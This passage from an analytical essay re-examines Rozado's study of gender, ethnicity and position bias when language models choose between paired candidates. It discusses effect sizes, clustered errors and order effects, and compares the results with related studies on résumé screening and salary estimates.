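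Both comparisons make sense. Because of the label swap, the same documents win 56.4% of the time under a woman's name and 43.6% under a man's. The 0.26 therefore measures the effect of swapping the two labels in a pair, while the 0.13 measures how far the models are from ignoring gender.

The benchmarks come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. In *A Power Primer* (1992), he counts an *h* of 0.20 as small and 0.50 as medium when comparing two independent percentages. When comparing one percentage with 50%, he uses the difference in percentage points and counts 5 points as small, 15 as medium and 25 as large. Women's share is 6.4 points above 50%, slightly more than the benchmark for small, just as 0.26 is slightly more than 0.20. The 0.13 compares one share with 50%, so the 0.20 benchmark doesn't apply to it, and falling below 0.20 doesn't make the effect less than small. A share would have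 to reach about 60% for its *h* against 50% to be 0.20.

"Small" is a fair description of the main gender result. Rozado also calls the names-only result small, though women's share there is 4.1 points above 50%, just short of a small effect. He calls the order effect (*h* = 0.29) "small-to-moderate" and, in the résumé study, called an *h* of 0.28 "small to medium", but both are much closer to small than to medium.

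These labels are only conventions. Cohen says he chose them subjectively, and he describes a medium effect as one that a careful observer could probably see with the naked eye. Whether an effect matters depends on the decision and how often it comes up. In the résumé study, Rozado notes that such effects have a limited impact in each case but can accumulate.

Suppose a candidate must win three rounds to be promoted, each against an equally good candidate of the other gender, as in the test. A woman would win all three about 18% of the time (0.564³) and a man about 8% (0.436³). The gap is hard to notice in one round, but over three rounds it makes a woman more than twice as likely as a man to be promoted.

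### Ethnicity on the same scale

To compare the four ethnic groups, Rozado uses a chi-square (χ²) test instead of a z-test. For each group, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected number of choices and divides the result by the expected number. It then adds up the four values. Chance alone gives a total above 7.8 one time in 20. In the favourable scenarios with the ethnicity field, the total was 87.01.

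His effect size here is Cramér's *V*, which removes the influence of sample size:

*V* = √(χ² / (*n* × 3)) = √(87.01 / 72,000) ≈ 0.035

The 3 is the number of groups minus one. Rozado doesn't give the number of choices in this run, but using the 24,000 in the design gives his *V*.

He describes the ethnicity effect (*V* = 0.035) as extremely small. It looks about seven times smaller than the gender effect (*h* = 0.26), but *V* and *h* are on different scales. Cohen's *w*, which is √(χ² / *n*), works for both. It is about 0.06 for ethnicity and 0.13 for gender, so the ethnicity effect is about half the size of the gender effect. It is still below 0.10, the value Cohen counts as small.

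Even very small effect sizes can matter in some settings. *Cohen's Conventions for Small, Medium, and Large Effects*, a short guide that urges caution with the labels, mentions a 1988 study of daily aspirin and heart attacks. The study found a correlation of 0.034, almost the same as Rozado's *V*.

The estimate that white candidates got about 22.4% of choices also comes from χ². Say their share is 25% minus *d*, and the other three groups split *d* equally. Then

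*w*² = (*d*² + 3(*d*/3)²) / 0.25 = 16*d*²/3

With *w* at 0.060, *d* is about 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

The χ² test assumes that all four groups appeared equally often, but Rozado doesn't report whether they did. If white candidates were in 45% of pairs instead of half, a model that ignored ethnicity would pick them 22.5% of the time, so that rate wouldn't be evidence of bias.

How likely this is depends on how he assigned the labels. If he drew new labels for each model, there were about 12,000 draws, and a group's share of appearances would rarely differ from 50% by more than one percentage point. If all 20 models shared one set of 600 labelled pairs, the standard error would be about two points, and a shortfall of five points would be unusual but possible. The roughly equal shares in the name-only run are some evidence against such an imbalance, if he assigned the groups the same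 way there. Counting the appearances in the answers he released would show whether there was one.

Sample size also explains why most single models showed no significant difference. According to Cohen, a test with four groups needs 1,090 observations for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. An effect of 0.06 would need about 3,000, but each model made only 1,200 choices per run.

### Are 24,000 choices really 24,000 observations?

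The standard error above is right for independent choices, like coin tosses. Rozado's choices came from repeated use of the same 20 models and 50 documents per scenario. Suppose one pair of op-eds makes gender matter more than usual, perhaps because of its topic. If all 20 models judged that pair, it affected 40 choices (20 models, two presentations each). Those 40 choices form a cluster and contain less information than 40 choices about 40 different pairs.

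In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, computed standard errors for Anthropic models on tests with related questions, first treating the questions as independent and then accounting for clusters. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, accounting for clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it made the error only 1.10 times as large. The right correction for Rozado's test could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

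The appendix doesn't specify whether all the models saw the same pairs. If they did, the 24,000 choices in a run concern only 600 pairs. In the worst case, all 40 choices about a pair would go to the same gender, and each pair would count as one observation. The standard error would then be √40, or about 6.3, times as large, and the *z* of 19.91 would drop to about 3.1, which is still significant. This case is also unrealistic, since every model would have to choose by gender in every pair and ignore the documents.

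The label swap, by contrast, makes the formula for independent choices overstate the error. The swap removes the luck of which gender gets the better document, but the formula still allows for that luck. If, for instance, the woman won both times in 20% of pairs and the man both times in 7%, the standard error would be about 0.23 points instead of 0.32, before any allowance for shared documents. Miller recommends comparing two language models on the same questions for a similar reason.

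Whether the published interval is too narrow therefore depends on what it is supposed to cover. If Rozado reran the same models on the same pairs, the new result would probably fall inside it. That is less certain for a run with new op-eds and new personnel files. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) discusses the "fixed-effect fallacy", a known mistake in psychology in which researchers treat the examples they used as if no others were possible. The fifty op-eds are a sample of all those an editor might receive, and the published interval doesn't account for how the result might change with a different sample.

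The same goes for the scenarios. If the models chose women exactly 50% of the time in the two medical scenarios and 57.7% in each of the other ten, treating the 12 scenarios as 12 observations would give a standard error of about 0.86 points, 2.7 times the original, and an interval of roughly 54.5% to 58.3%. Any variation among the ten would widen it. This interval is a better guide than the published one to what the models might do in a similar decision that Rozado didn't test, but it is still rough because he chose the scenarios himself instead of drawing them at random.

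Generalising to other models is harder. Each model started every choice afresh, so its answers can be independent draws from that one model. But *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating 1,200 answers from GPT-4o like answers from 1,200 people makes the sample look larger than it is. The 20 models aren't fully independent of each other either. Ten of them come from six developers, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. That finding is about mistakes on test questions, but similar training could also make models share a preference for women.

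*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results as a description of the models tested when a study includes few independent models. That seems right here, because the 56.4% figure describes 20 models that were current in 2025, and a confidence interval can't extend it to the models of late 2026.

Rozado could have dealt with much of this by resampling whole scenarios, documents or models, instead of single choices, and seeing how much the result varied. Others could still do this with the answers he released, using software such as the Python library in *evalci* (2026). Rozado's intervals are probably too narrow for most purposes, but *evalci* notes that most evaluations of language models are published without any error bars.

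### How much extra error can each result take?

Without a full reanalysis, it is still possible to work out how far the published errors could grow before each result stopped being significant:

| Result | Published statistic | Largest increase in error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-listed over second-listed, favourable | *z* = 22.66 | 11.6 times |
| Women over men, favourable, field and name | *z* = 19.91 | 10.2 times |
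| Women over men, favourable, name only | *z* = 12.81 | 6.5 times |
| Fewer choices for white candidates, favourable | χ² = 87.01 | 3.3 times |
| Men over women, unfavourable | *z* = −4.06 | 2.1 times |

The order effect and the women's lead in the favourable scenarios are solid. With both field and name, about 230 independent choices would have been enough to make the women's lead significant. The name-only lead is smaller, but it would barely remain significant even in the worst case of 6.3.

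The ethnicity result is much less secure. If the errors were three times as large, χ² would fall to about 9.7, not far above the cut-off of 7.8, and that calculation ignores any doubt about how often each group appeared. The result is best treated as a possible small disadvantage for white candidates that someone should check in the released data.

The slight lean towards men in the unfavourable scenarios may not be general. Tripling the standard errors lowers *z* to about 1.4. If the whole lean came from the relationship dispute, treating each scenario as one observation would give a *z* of 1. These models could still have a real tendency to blame the man in relationship disputes, but that would be little evidence of a similar lean in layoffs or arrests.

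## Why did the first candidate listed win more often?

In the favourable gender scenarios, the models chose the candidate listed first 57.2% of the time, a slightly larger lead than women had over men. Rozado saw this order effect in many but not all of the 20 models, and the favourable ethnicity runs showed a similar effect. It was much weaker or absent in the unfavourable scenarios. The effect was larger in the earlier résumé study, where the candidate listed first won 63.5% of choices and 21 of 22 models significantly favoured that position. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured the second.

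Each gender came first once per pair, so the published shares are enough to work out how position and gender combined. Let *x* be how often a woman listed first won, and *y* how often a man listed first won, both in per cent. Then

(*x* + *y*) / 2 = 57.2 and (*x* + 100 − *y*) / 2 = 56.4

which gives *x* = 63.6 and *y* = 50.8. A woman listed first usually beat the man below her, while a man listed first only just broke even. In the résumé study, the same calculation gives 70.4% and 56.6%. If a company's software listed candidates alphabetically, Adams would have this advantage over Young in every comparison.

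Chance could have affected this result despite the label swap, because the documents kept their places and the better ones could have come first more often. In the worst case, all 20 models saw the same 600 pairs and always agreed on the better document. The standard error would then be about two percentage points, and luck would produce a gap of 7.2 points or more less than one time in a thousand. So luck alone is an unlikely explanation, provided that Rozado put the documents in random order. Luck could still have moved the figure by a point or two, so it is unclear whether the figure truly differs from women's 56.4%.

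### Strong and weak candidates

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found a pattern that might explain why good and bad outcomes differed. They asked three models to pick the stronger of two résumés. Both résumés in a pair had the same level of quality, and the models saw every pair in both orders, which separates position from content. The table shows how often each model chose the résumé listed first when both candidates had the same gender:

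| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first résumé when both were excellent and the second when both were weak, but they switched at different points. Paint colours for a child's room gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model that Rozado also used, chose the first colour 91% of the time between robin's egg blue and aqua, but only 2% of the time between onyx and obsidian. Order probably matters much less for ordinary pairs, because the researchers deliberately used closely matched options.

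Yin and colleagues suggest that a model might compare each option with a standard it learned in training and exaggerate how far above or below that standard the option is. This idea doesn't easily explain their tests with three options, where some models favoured the middle one.

Rozado's favourable scenarios fit the pattern, because leading models wrote the op-eds and applications and most of these were probably competent. GPT-4o-mini was also tested in the résumé study and chose the first candidate more often there, as it did with the best résumés here.

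The unfavourable scenarios fit this explanation less well. Their documents describe things like failed projects and problem tenants. If models treat the candidates as weak options, the second should have had a clear lead, but Rozado found little or no effect. The question is also reversed, so a model that rates the second of two weak employees higher should lay off the first.

Opposite order effects in different models could have cancelled out, since the models switch at different points. Anyone could check this by counting each model's choices by position in the answers Rozado released. The count would also matter for gender, since a strong order effect can hide a gender preference. In Yin and colleagues' mixed pairs, GPT-4o-mini always chose the second of two weak résumés, so women won exactly half the time. Women won 67% of the time among good résumés, where position mattered less. Strong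 but opposite order effects among the 20 models could also have hidden a gender preference in the unfavourable scenarios.

If each model's choices turn out to be close to even, the content of the documents is more likely to have determined most of the unfavourable choices.

### Breaking a tie or overturning a preference

If a model has no preference between two candidates, choosing the one listed first just breaks the tie. The effect is more serious when the model would otherwise prefer the second candidate, because the order then leads it to choose the one it rates lower. Yin and colleagues call this a distortion.

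A model that slightly prefers one candidate can produce the same results as a model with no preference. Suppose a model scores candidate A at 5 and candidate B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever is listed first. A wins 5.2 to 5.1 when A is listed first, and B wins 5.3 to 5 when B is listed first. Each candidate wins once, as would happen if the model scored them equally.

Yin and colleagues solve this by asking many times at a higher temperature, which makes the answers more random. At a temperature of 0, a model gives its most likely answer almost every time. At 1, it picks answers according to their probabilities, so a less likely answer sometimes comes up.

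In the example, chance can be represented by adding a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of whoever comes first:

- With A first, A wins if 5.2 plus the random amount is more than 5.1. Any amount above −0.1 is enough, which is 0.5 of a range 0.8 wide, or 62.5%.
- With B first, B wins if 5.3 plus the random amount is more than 5. Any amount above −0.3 is enough, which is 0.7 of 0.8, or 87.5%.

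B therefore wins 87.5% of the time from first place and 37.5% from second, an average of 62.5%. The order effect is still large, since whoever comes first wins 75% of the time, but the preference for B is now visible.

More generally, let *g* be the difference in value and let the random amount lie between −*r* and *r*. If *r* is large enough for either candidate to win in either order, then

B's average share = 1/2 + *g* / (2*r*)

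The bonus for being first no longer affects the result. But too much randomness hides the preference again. With *r* = 1, B's share would be only 55%.

Yin and colleagues ran 600 comparisons at a temperature of 1 for each of 12 pairs of résumés and 12 pairs of colours. They found a significant preference in five of the résumé pairs and eight of the colour pairs. The favoured résumé won between 54% and 66% of the time, so the preferences between these similar candidates were mostly mild. The results still show that some of the order effects did more than break ties.

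### What do newer models do?

This test uses the model's own preference as the standard, and the model could be wrong about who is better. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used pairs in which one résumé was known to be stronger. They took a résumé that met a job's requirements and made other versions by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. All four models they tested chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. The increase was 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra.

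When the stronger résumé came first, those two models chose it less than half the time. The prompt allowed ties, so the weaker résumé didn't necessarily win the rest. But a tie would also be a mistake, and the models made more mistakes in one order than in the other. This is good evidence that order can affect a judgment even when one résumé is stronger.

Order affects models much less on exam questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer among the four options of a multiple-choice exam. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy varied by 8.1 points when it answered directly, but by only 1.5 points when prompted to think step by step. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's contrasting result on résumés suggests that a small order effect on exams does not guarantee a small one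 when a model compares people.

Some models also usually choose the better candidate when one résumé is clearly stronger. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of résumés in random order. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate 96% of the time, so the order can't have led it to the wrong candidate often.

Order seems to matter more when candidates are nearly tied, especially if the model has to choose. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine fairly small open models pairs of résumés that differed only in whether they had a section on activities and interests. The models mostly picked the first résumé when they had to choose, but when the prompt allowed a tie, seven of the nine called at least 94% of the pairs equal. Rozado's op-ed prompt didn't offer a tie, so tie-breaking may explain some of the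 57.2% he found for the first candidate.

The order effect can persist when ties are allowed, though it may be small. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank four applicants for jobs, loans or medical care. Being listed first raised an applicant by an average of 0.11 of a rank, or about one place in every nine rankings. That was roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender in the same rankings, but the difference could be due to chance.

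The effect of order can vary a lot between tasks, even for one model. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, swapping the order of the options changed the winner in nearly half of the pairs.

Newer models don't always favour the first option either. *PerSo* (2026) had 15 models choose between two persuaders. Twelve picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three, including two versions of DeepSeek-V3, leaned towards the second.

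The layout of the prompt may be part of the reason. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models choose the better of two summaries of a news article. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the model and the layout. The models usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first one if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after.

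In Rozado's op-ed prompt, the question comes before both op-eds, so it is closer to the first. This could have helped the first candidate, although a short question may not have the same effect as a full article. If the prompts for the unfavourable scenarios had the same layout, the question's position also wouldn't explain why the effect was missing there. Moving the question to the end would be an easy way to test this explanation.

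### Does averaging over orders solve the problem?

Rozado recommends that organisations base each automated decision on the average of several evaluations, with the candidates in a random order each time. A single evaluation in random order would stop Adams from always having the advantage over Young, but the result could still depend on which candidate was listed first.

Averaging the results over both orders keeps either candidate from benefiting from position. If a candidate wins 80% of the time when listed first and 60% when listed second, the average is 70%. The label swap works the same way.

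Yin and colleagues don't think this reliably fixes the problem. If the order effect is strong, each candidate wins whenever they come first, and both average 50%. In the example without randomness, repeating the test would never show that the model values B more. The even split is still a useful warning that the model has no stable answer, and an organisation could pass such cases to a person.

Yin and colleagues instead propose repeating the question in both orders at a higher temperature. In practice, this is close to Rozado's advice, which also involves repetition. His test used default temperatures, which usually allow some randomness in the answers. Their objection applies mainly to organisations that set the temperature near 0 to get consistent answers.

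A few repetitions may not be enough. In the example with randomness, after ten evaluations, five in each order, B would be ahead about 72% of the time and A 9% of the time, with ties making up the rest. After 100 evaluations, B would be ahead more than 99% of the time. Running 100 evaluations may be practical for a board seat but not for a large pile of job applications, where every pair would need that many.

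Raising the temperature can also fail to reveal a preference. GPT-4o-mini chose the first of the two best résumés every time, even at a temperature of 1. Each résumé then wins exactly half of the comparisons, whatever the model's underlying preference. This would count as indifference under Yin and colleagues' definitions, but the test couldn't have detected a preference if there was one. And Anthropic's newest interface has no temperature setting.

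Changing the wording of the prompt might also add variation. Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia found that ChatGPT consistently favoured the first option, and that combining the results of several differently worded prompts cancelled out the bias, according to a press release from Columbia Business School (2025).

None of these methods would remove the preference for women, since Rozado's 56.4% is already an average over both positions.

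## Does the result depend on how the model is asked?

How the model is asked changes the size of the gap between men and women and can even reverse it. In Rozado's résumé study, models clearly favored women when comparing two candidates, but only very slightly when scoring each résumé alone. When other researchers asked models to estimate salaries, the models gave men higher figures.

### The résumé study

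Rozado had 13 models write ten résumés and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations. For every job description, each of the 22 models chose between a man's and a woman's résumé from the same occupation, once with the original names and once with the names swapped. That makes 22 × 70 × 10 × 2 = 30,800 choices, of which 30,690 were valid.

He then changed what the models saw:

| What the models saw | Result |
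| --- | --- |
| Two résumés with names | Women 56.9%, men 43.1% |
| Names and an explicit gender field | Women 58.9%, men 41.1% |
| "Candidate A" for the man, "Candidate B" for the woman | Candidate A 52.3%, Candidate B 47.7% |
| The same labels, shared equally between men and women | Even split between men and women |
| Pronouns beside one of the two names | With pronouns 53.0%, without 47.0% |
| One résumé at a time, scored from 1 to 10 | Slightly higher scores for women (*d* = 0.09) |

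With names alone, women's lead was significant in all 22 models. Women led in all 70 occupations, though their lead among carpenters was not significant. The lead tended to be larger in occupations where more women work (a correlation of 0.48), so the models seem to have combined a general preference for women with a stereotype about who does which job.

The gender field added 2.0 percentage points to women's share, close to the 2.3 points it added in the favourable scenarios of the 2026 test.

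In the run with neutral labels, Candidate A was always the man. Men appeared to have a small lead, but only because the models favored the letter A. Once Rozado balanced the labels, men and women won equally often. The résumés were the same as before, so this also confirms that the names had caused women's lead.

Pronouns helped both men and women, and being listed first helped even more. Pronouns, list order and the letter A have nothing to do with ability, so their effect on the choice suggests that many of the contests were nearly tied.

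### One at a time or side by side?

In the 2026 report, Rozado writes that models seem to produce "fairer results" when they assess candidates individually, at least for professional qualifications. None of the report's experiments tested this. The evidence comes from his résumé study and is shown in the last row of the table.

Cohen's *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary. Rozado calls 0.09 negligible, but *d* can't be compared directly with a selection share. His figures imply that he divided by the standard deviation of the difference between two scores. If those differences follow a bell curve, the woman gets the higher score in about 53.6% of comparisons, ignoring ties. If he compared each résumé with itself under another name, the figure for real contests would be lower, because the résumés would differ too. A share of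 53.6% is a lead of 7.2 points, compared with 13.8 points when the models chose between two résumés. Scoring people separately therefore seems to have removed about half or more of women's lead, but perhaps not all of it.

Rozado also reports that the gap was not significant for any single model, which is hard to reconcile with his pooled result. The pooled gap was 16.14 standard errors from zero (*t* = 16.14). If the 22 models each contributed the same number of comparisons, at least one must have had a *t* of 16.14 / √22 ≈ 3.4 or more, which would be significant even after correcting for 22 tests. He may have used fewer comparisons in the single-model tests, or one of the results may be wrong.

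*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested both ways of asking on ten open-weight models. In the paper's example, one prompt asks whether a school that needs a maths teacher should hire Mary, and the other asks whether it should hire Mary or James. On one set of favourable scenarios, all ten models leaned towards women by 3 to 77 percentage points when they had to choose. When the models answered yes or no about one person at a time, the gap was never more than about 5 points.

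Some of these leads are far larger than Rozado's 12.8 points, probably because the prompts contained almost no information about the people. When a prompt contained enough information to work out the right answer, the results of the two ways of asking did not differ significantly. Judging people one at a time should therefore help most when little distinguishes them.

The prompts also told the models to reason step by step, which made the gaps larger. Without that instruction, women's lead in Llama 3.1 70B fell from 77 points to 24. But Rozado found no consistent link between a model's use of extra reasoning and the size of women's lead.

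Asking a yes-or-no question about each candidate also leaves part of the decision unmade, because a model can approve both Mary and James when the school has only one post.

Judging people one at a time doesn't guarantee an even result either. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models on 120 real, anonymised résumés. The models were told that places were limited and asked whether to hire each candidate. Overall, they were about 14.5% more likely to recommend hiring a woman than a man with the same résumé.

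### Passing a direct test and failing a comparison

Comparisons can also bring out stereotypes that don't favour women. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with existing bias tests, on which GPT-4 did well. On a standard set of questions about gender stereotypes, it chose "can't answer" 99.8% of the time. In 70 hypothetical decisions about one person at a time, it answered yes for 90.3% of the women and 89.5% of the men.

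They then had models write short profiles of two people and assign each a role. In one task, a married couple were to lead two workshops, one on careers and one on home life. In a typical answer, the model gave Daniel the career workshop because of his corporate experience and Julia the home workshop because of her interest in managing a home.

GPT-4's answers were less biased, but still stereotyped, when the researchers asked about only one spouse and one workshop. On a scale from 0 (always no) to 1 (always yes), its answers scored 1.00 for a man leading the career workshop and for a woman leading the home workshop. They scored 0.94 for a woman leading the career workshop and 0.69 for a man leading the home workshop.

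*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) used the same kind of comparison in clinical settings. About 66% of valid decisions put the marginalised group at a disadvantage, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

These results support Rozado's view that comparing candidates brings out biases that single assessments can hide. They also show that the bias does not always favour women. However, GPT-4 wrote the profiles after being told whom they described, so Daniel's corporate experience was already the product of a stereotype, and the final choice may have added little further bias. Rozado avoided this problem by adding the labels after the documents were finished. Bai and colleagues also used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

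### When the model has to choose

The same small preference can look large in one test and tiny in another. Suppose a model rates documents out of 100 and adds 1.28 points for a woman. The two documents in a pair differ by up to 10 points in either direction, and every difference is equally likely. The woman then wins

1/2 + 1.28 / (2 × 10) = 56.4%

of the time, as in Rozado's favourable scenarios. If the documents differ by up to 50 points, she wins only 51.3% of the time. If they are exactly equal, she always wins, because the bonus is the only difference.

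On a scale from 1 to 10, the bonus is worth about 0.13 points. A model that rounds to whole numbers would usually give a man and a woman with the same record the same score, so the scores could look almost equal even though the model's preference hadn't changed. If an employer then asked the model to choose between candidates with equal scores, the preference would affect the choice.

One remedy is to let the model decline. Marcuzzi and colleagues added a third answer, "Prefer not to answer", and in the favourable scenarios the models used it 38% to 98% of the time. The researchers consider its effect limited because the remaining choices often stayed lopsided. But it also matters how many choices remain. The table shows the gap between men and women in percentage points:

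| Model | Gap when forced to choose | Share declined | Gap in remaining choices | Gap over all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.4 | 91.9% | 32.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.2 | 93.1% | 24.2 | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.0 | 96.3% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.6 | 38.4% | 35.0 | 21.6 |

The last column multiplies the remaining gap by the share of questions on which the model still chose someone. The option removes nearly all of the gap for the first three models, if whoever handles the undecided cases treats men and women alike. It removes none of the gap for Llama 4 Scout, which seems to have declined mainly in cases it would otherwise have split evenly between men and women.

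Many models choose a neutral answer when one is available. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to questions about their preferences. When asked directly, they gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The models in Rozado's test named one of the candidates almost every time, so his data can't show how often they would have called two candidates equal.

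The interface can matter as much as the wording. Havinga asked a model called granite-switch ambiguous questions about men and women. The model chose one person in 61% of the questions through an interface that returns a probability for each listed answer, but in only 9% when it answered in text. The interfaces may run different computations, so the difference may not come from format alone, but a company that switched from one to the other would still see it.

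Telling a model to pick at random is a poor way to break ties. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 70B's lead for women in the favourable scenarios fell only from 77 to 72 points. An employer who wants a lottery would do better to draw the name with ordinary software.

### Why would models estimate higher salaries for men?

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public dataset and made twelve versions of each, for men and women in six ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in four ways:

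- the name and title (Mr, Mrs or Ms)
- the pronouns
- a clause about affiliations and, for some groups, languages
- a few descriptive words, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman

Five models estimated a salary for each version: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and one model each from DeepSeek, Meta's Llama family and Mistral. Each played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82% ($756 to $2,715 a year). The gap appeared in every ethnic group and in all 48 ways the researchers analysed the data.

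The fairness-trained role didn't reliably reduce the gap. Telling the models to go by the name only, while still showing them the whole résumé, widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations.

The models also recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment of each candidate. Their top suggestion was a managerial job 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men than for women. The assessments described women in warmer terms and men as more assertive, but much of this repeated words that the researchers had put into the résumés.

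To find out which cues drove the salary gap, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined men's names with the women's descriptive words and vice versa. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so they used the other four models. These are the increases in estimated salary for the male version when the models played the ordinary recruiter:

| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptive words | Both together |
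| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the senior role, the words typical of the male versions again raised the estimate in all four models. The man's name, title and pronouns significantly changed only Llama's estimate, raising it by 1.99%. Where these identity cues had a clear effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

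The effect of the descriptive words is not necessarily gender bias, since a technical lead may earn more than a people manager, whatever their gender. The effect of the name, title and pronouns is better evidence of bias because they are irrelevant to the work.

Picking the better candidate and estimating a salary are different tasks. A salary estimate is partly a forecast of what employers pay, and on average employers pay women less. So a model could rate a woman as the better candidate and still give her a lower salary estimate. Keita and colleagues think that what a study asks the model to produce may explain why studies disagree, but they didn't test this.

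Gerszberg and colleagues provide the best evidence that models can favor women in one task and men in another. The models they tested were more likely to hire women and mostly rated them as better qualified, yet five of the seven offered women less pay on average. The models judged one résumé at a time in every task, so a switch between comparing and scoring can't explain the reversal. The pay gaps were smaller than in real life. Even for Mistral, which had some of the largest gaps, the difference across all industries was less than 3 cents per dollar, compared with 16 cents in the US figure the researchers cite.

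The two studies' findings on GPT-4o-mini may not conflict. It picked women more often in Rozado's study, and in Keita and colleagues' experiment a man's name didn't significantly raise its salary estimates. The gap in those estimates came from the descriptive words, which Rozado's test didn't vary.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, suggests that gendered language in a job advertisement may also affect which gender a model favours.

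An employer who used a model to choose staff and set their pay could end up favouring women for jobs and men for pay. The two biases would not cancel out, because some men would miss out on jobs and some women would be paid less.

### What can documents written by models show about real files?

Documents written by models are good for testing whether a label affects a choice, because the same text can be given either label. The preference for women doesn't seem to depend on such documents. Gerszberg and colleagues found it with real résumés, though only for hiring and with older models.

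Rozado argues that his synthetic résumés probably resemble real ones because models learn from vast amounts of internet text. This is plausible for résumés and op-eds, which are easy to find online, but less certain for police reports, triage notes and social workers' reports, which are mostly confidential. Their training data probably includes fewer real examples of these, so the synthetic versions may leave out details that would settle an actual case.

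The size of the preference is harder to generalize to real files. Women's share depends on how similar the documents are, as the example with the 1.28-point bonus shows. A bank's mortgage applications probably vary more than the 50 applications that ten models wrote from similar prompts, and the label would then decide fewer cases. The 56.4% therefore does not predict how many women a bank's model would approve.

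A model could prefer women's names and still choose more men if real men's files contain more of the words that raised salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' experiment. A test with swapped labels would miss this effect. But a language model also wrote those words, and no human raters checked how masculine or feminine they seem. The experiment shows that such words can affect a salary estimate, but not how often they appear in real men's and women's files.

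An employer could test both effects on its old promotion files. Swapping only the names and gender labels would measure their effect. Removing them instead would show whether the model still favoured one gender's files, though the employer would then have to work out whether the cause was wording or merit.

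## Do other studies find the same preference?

Most other studies also find that language models favour women, although the size of the preference varies a lot and a few tests show no preference or one for men. The results for race and ethnicity conflict. None of the studies below repeated Rozado's experiment with his prompts and documents. They tested related questions in other ways, so a preference that also appears in their results is unlikely to be a quirk of his design, but there are many possible reasons for a different result.

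### Early tests, 2023 and 2024

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first broad tests, which researchers at Anthropic ran on their own model, Claude 2.0. They wrote 70 yes-or-no questions, each about one person. Several closely resemble Rozado's favourable scenarios, such as those about mortgages, rental applications, start-up funding and organ transplants. They changed only the person's age, gender and race, which made 9,450 versions, and recorded how likely the model was to answer yes.

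Claude 2.0 was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. When only a name hinted at race, the racial gaps were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer significant. Similarly, in Rozado's ethnicity test, the slight disadvantage for white candidates disappeared without the explicit ethnicity field. But a yes in the Claude 2.0 test was always good for the person, so that test can't show what happens with layoffs or evictions.

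Gaebler and colleagues used real files from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. Each file had a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. The researchers changed names, pronouns and other clues to make eight versions of every file, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the versions from 1 to 5. They rated women moderately higher than men with the same file, and mostly rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), describes the models as "slightly favoring" women and non-white candidates.

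The district's name might have led the models to favour minority teachers, because the district is racially diverse. To check, Gaebler and colleagues replaced the name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia. They ran this check only on GPT-3.5, which showed similar gaps.

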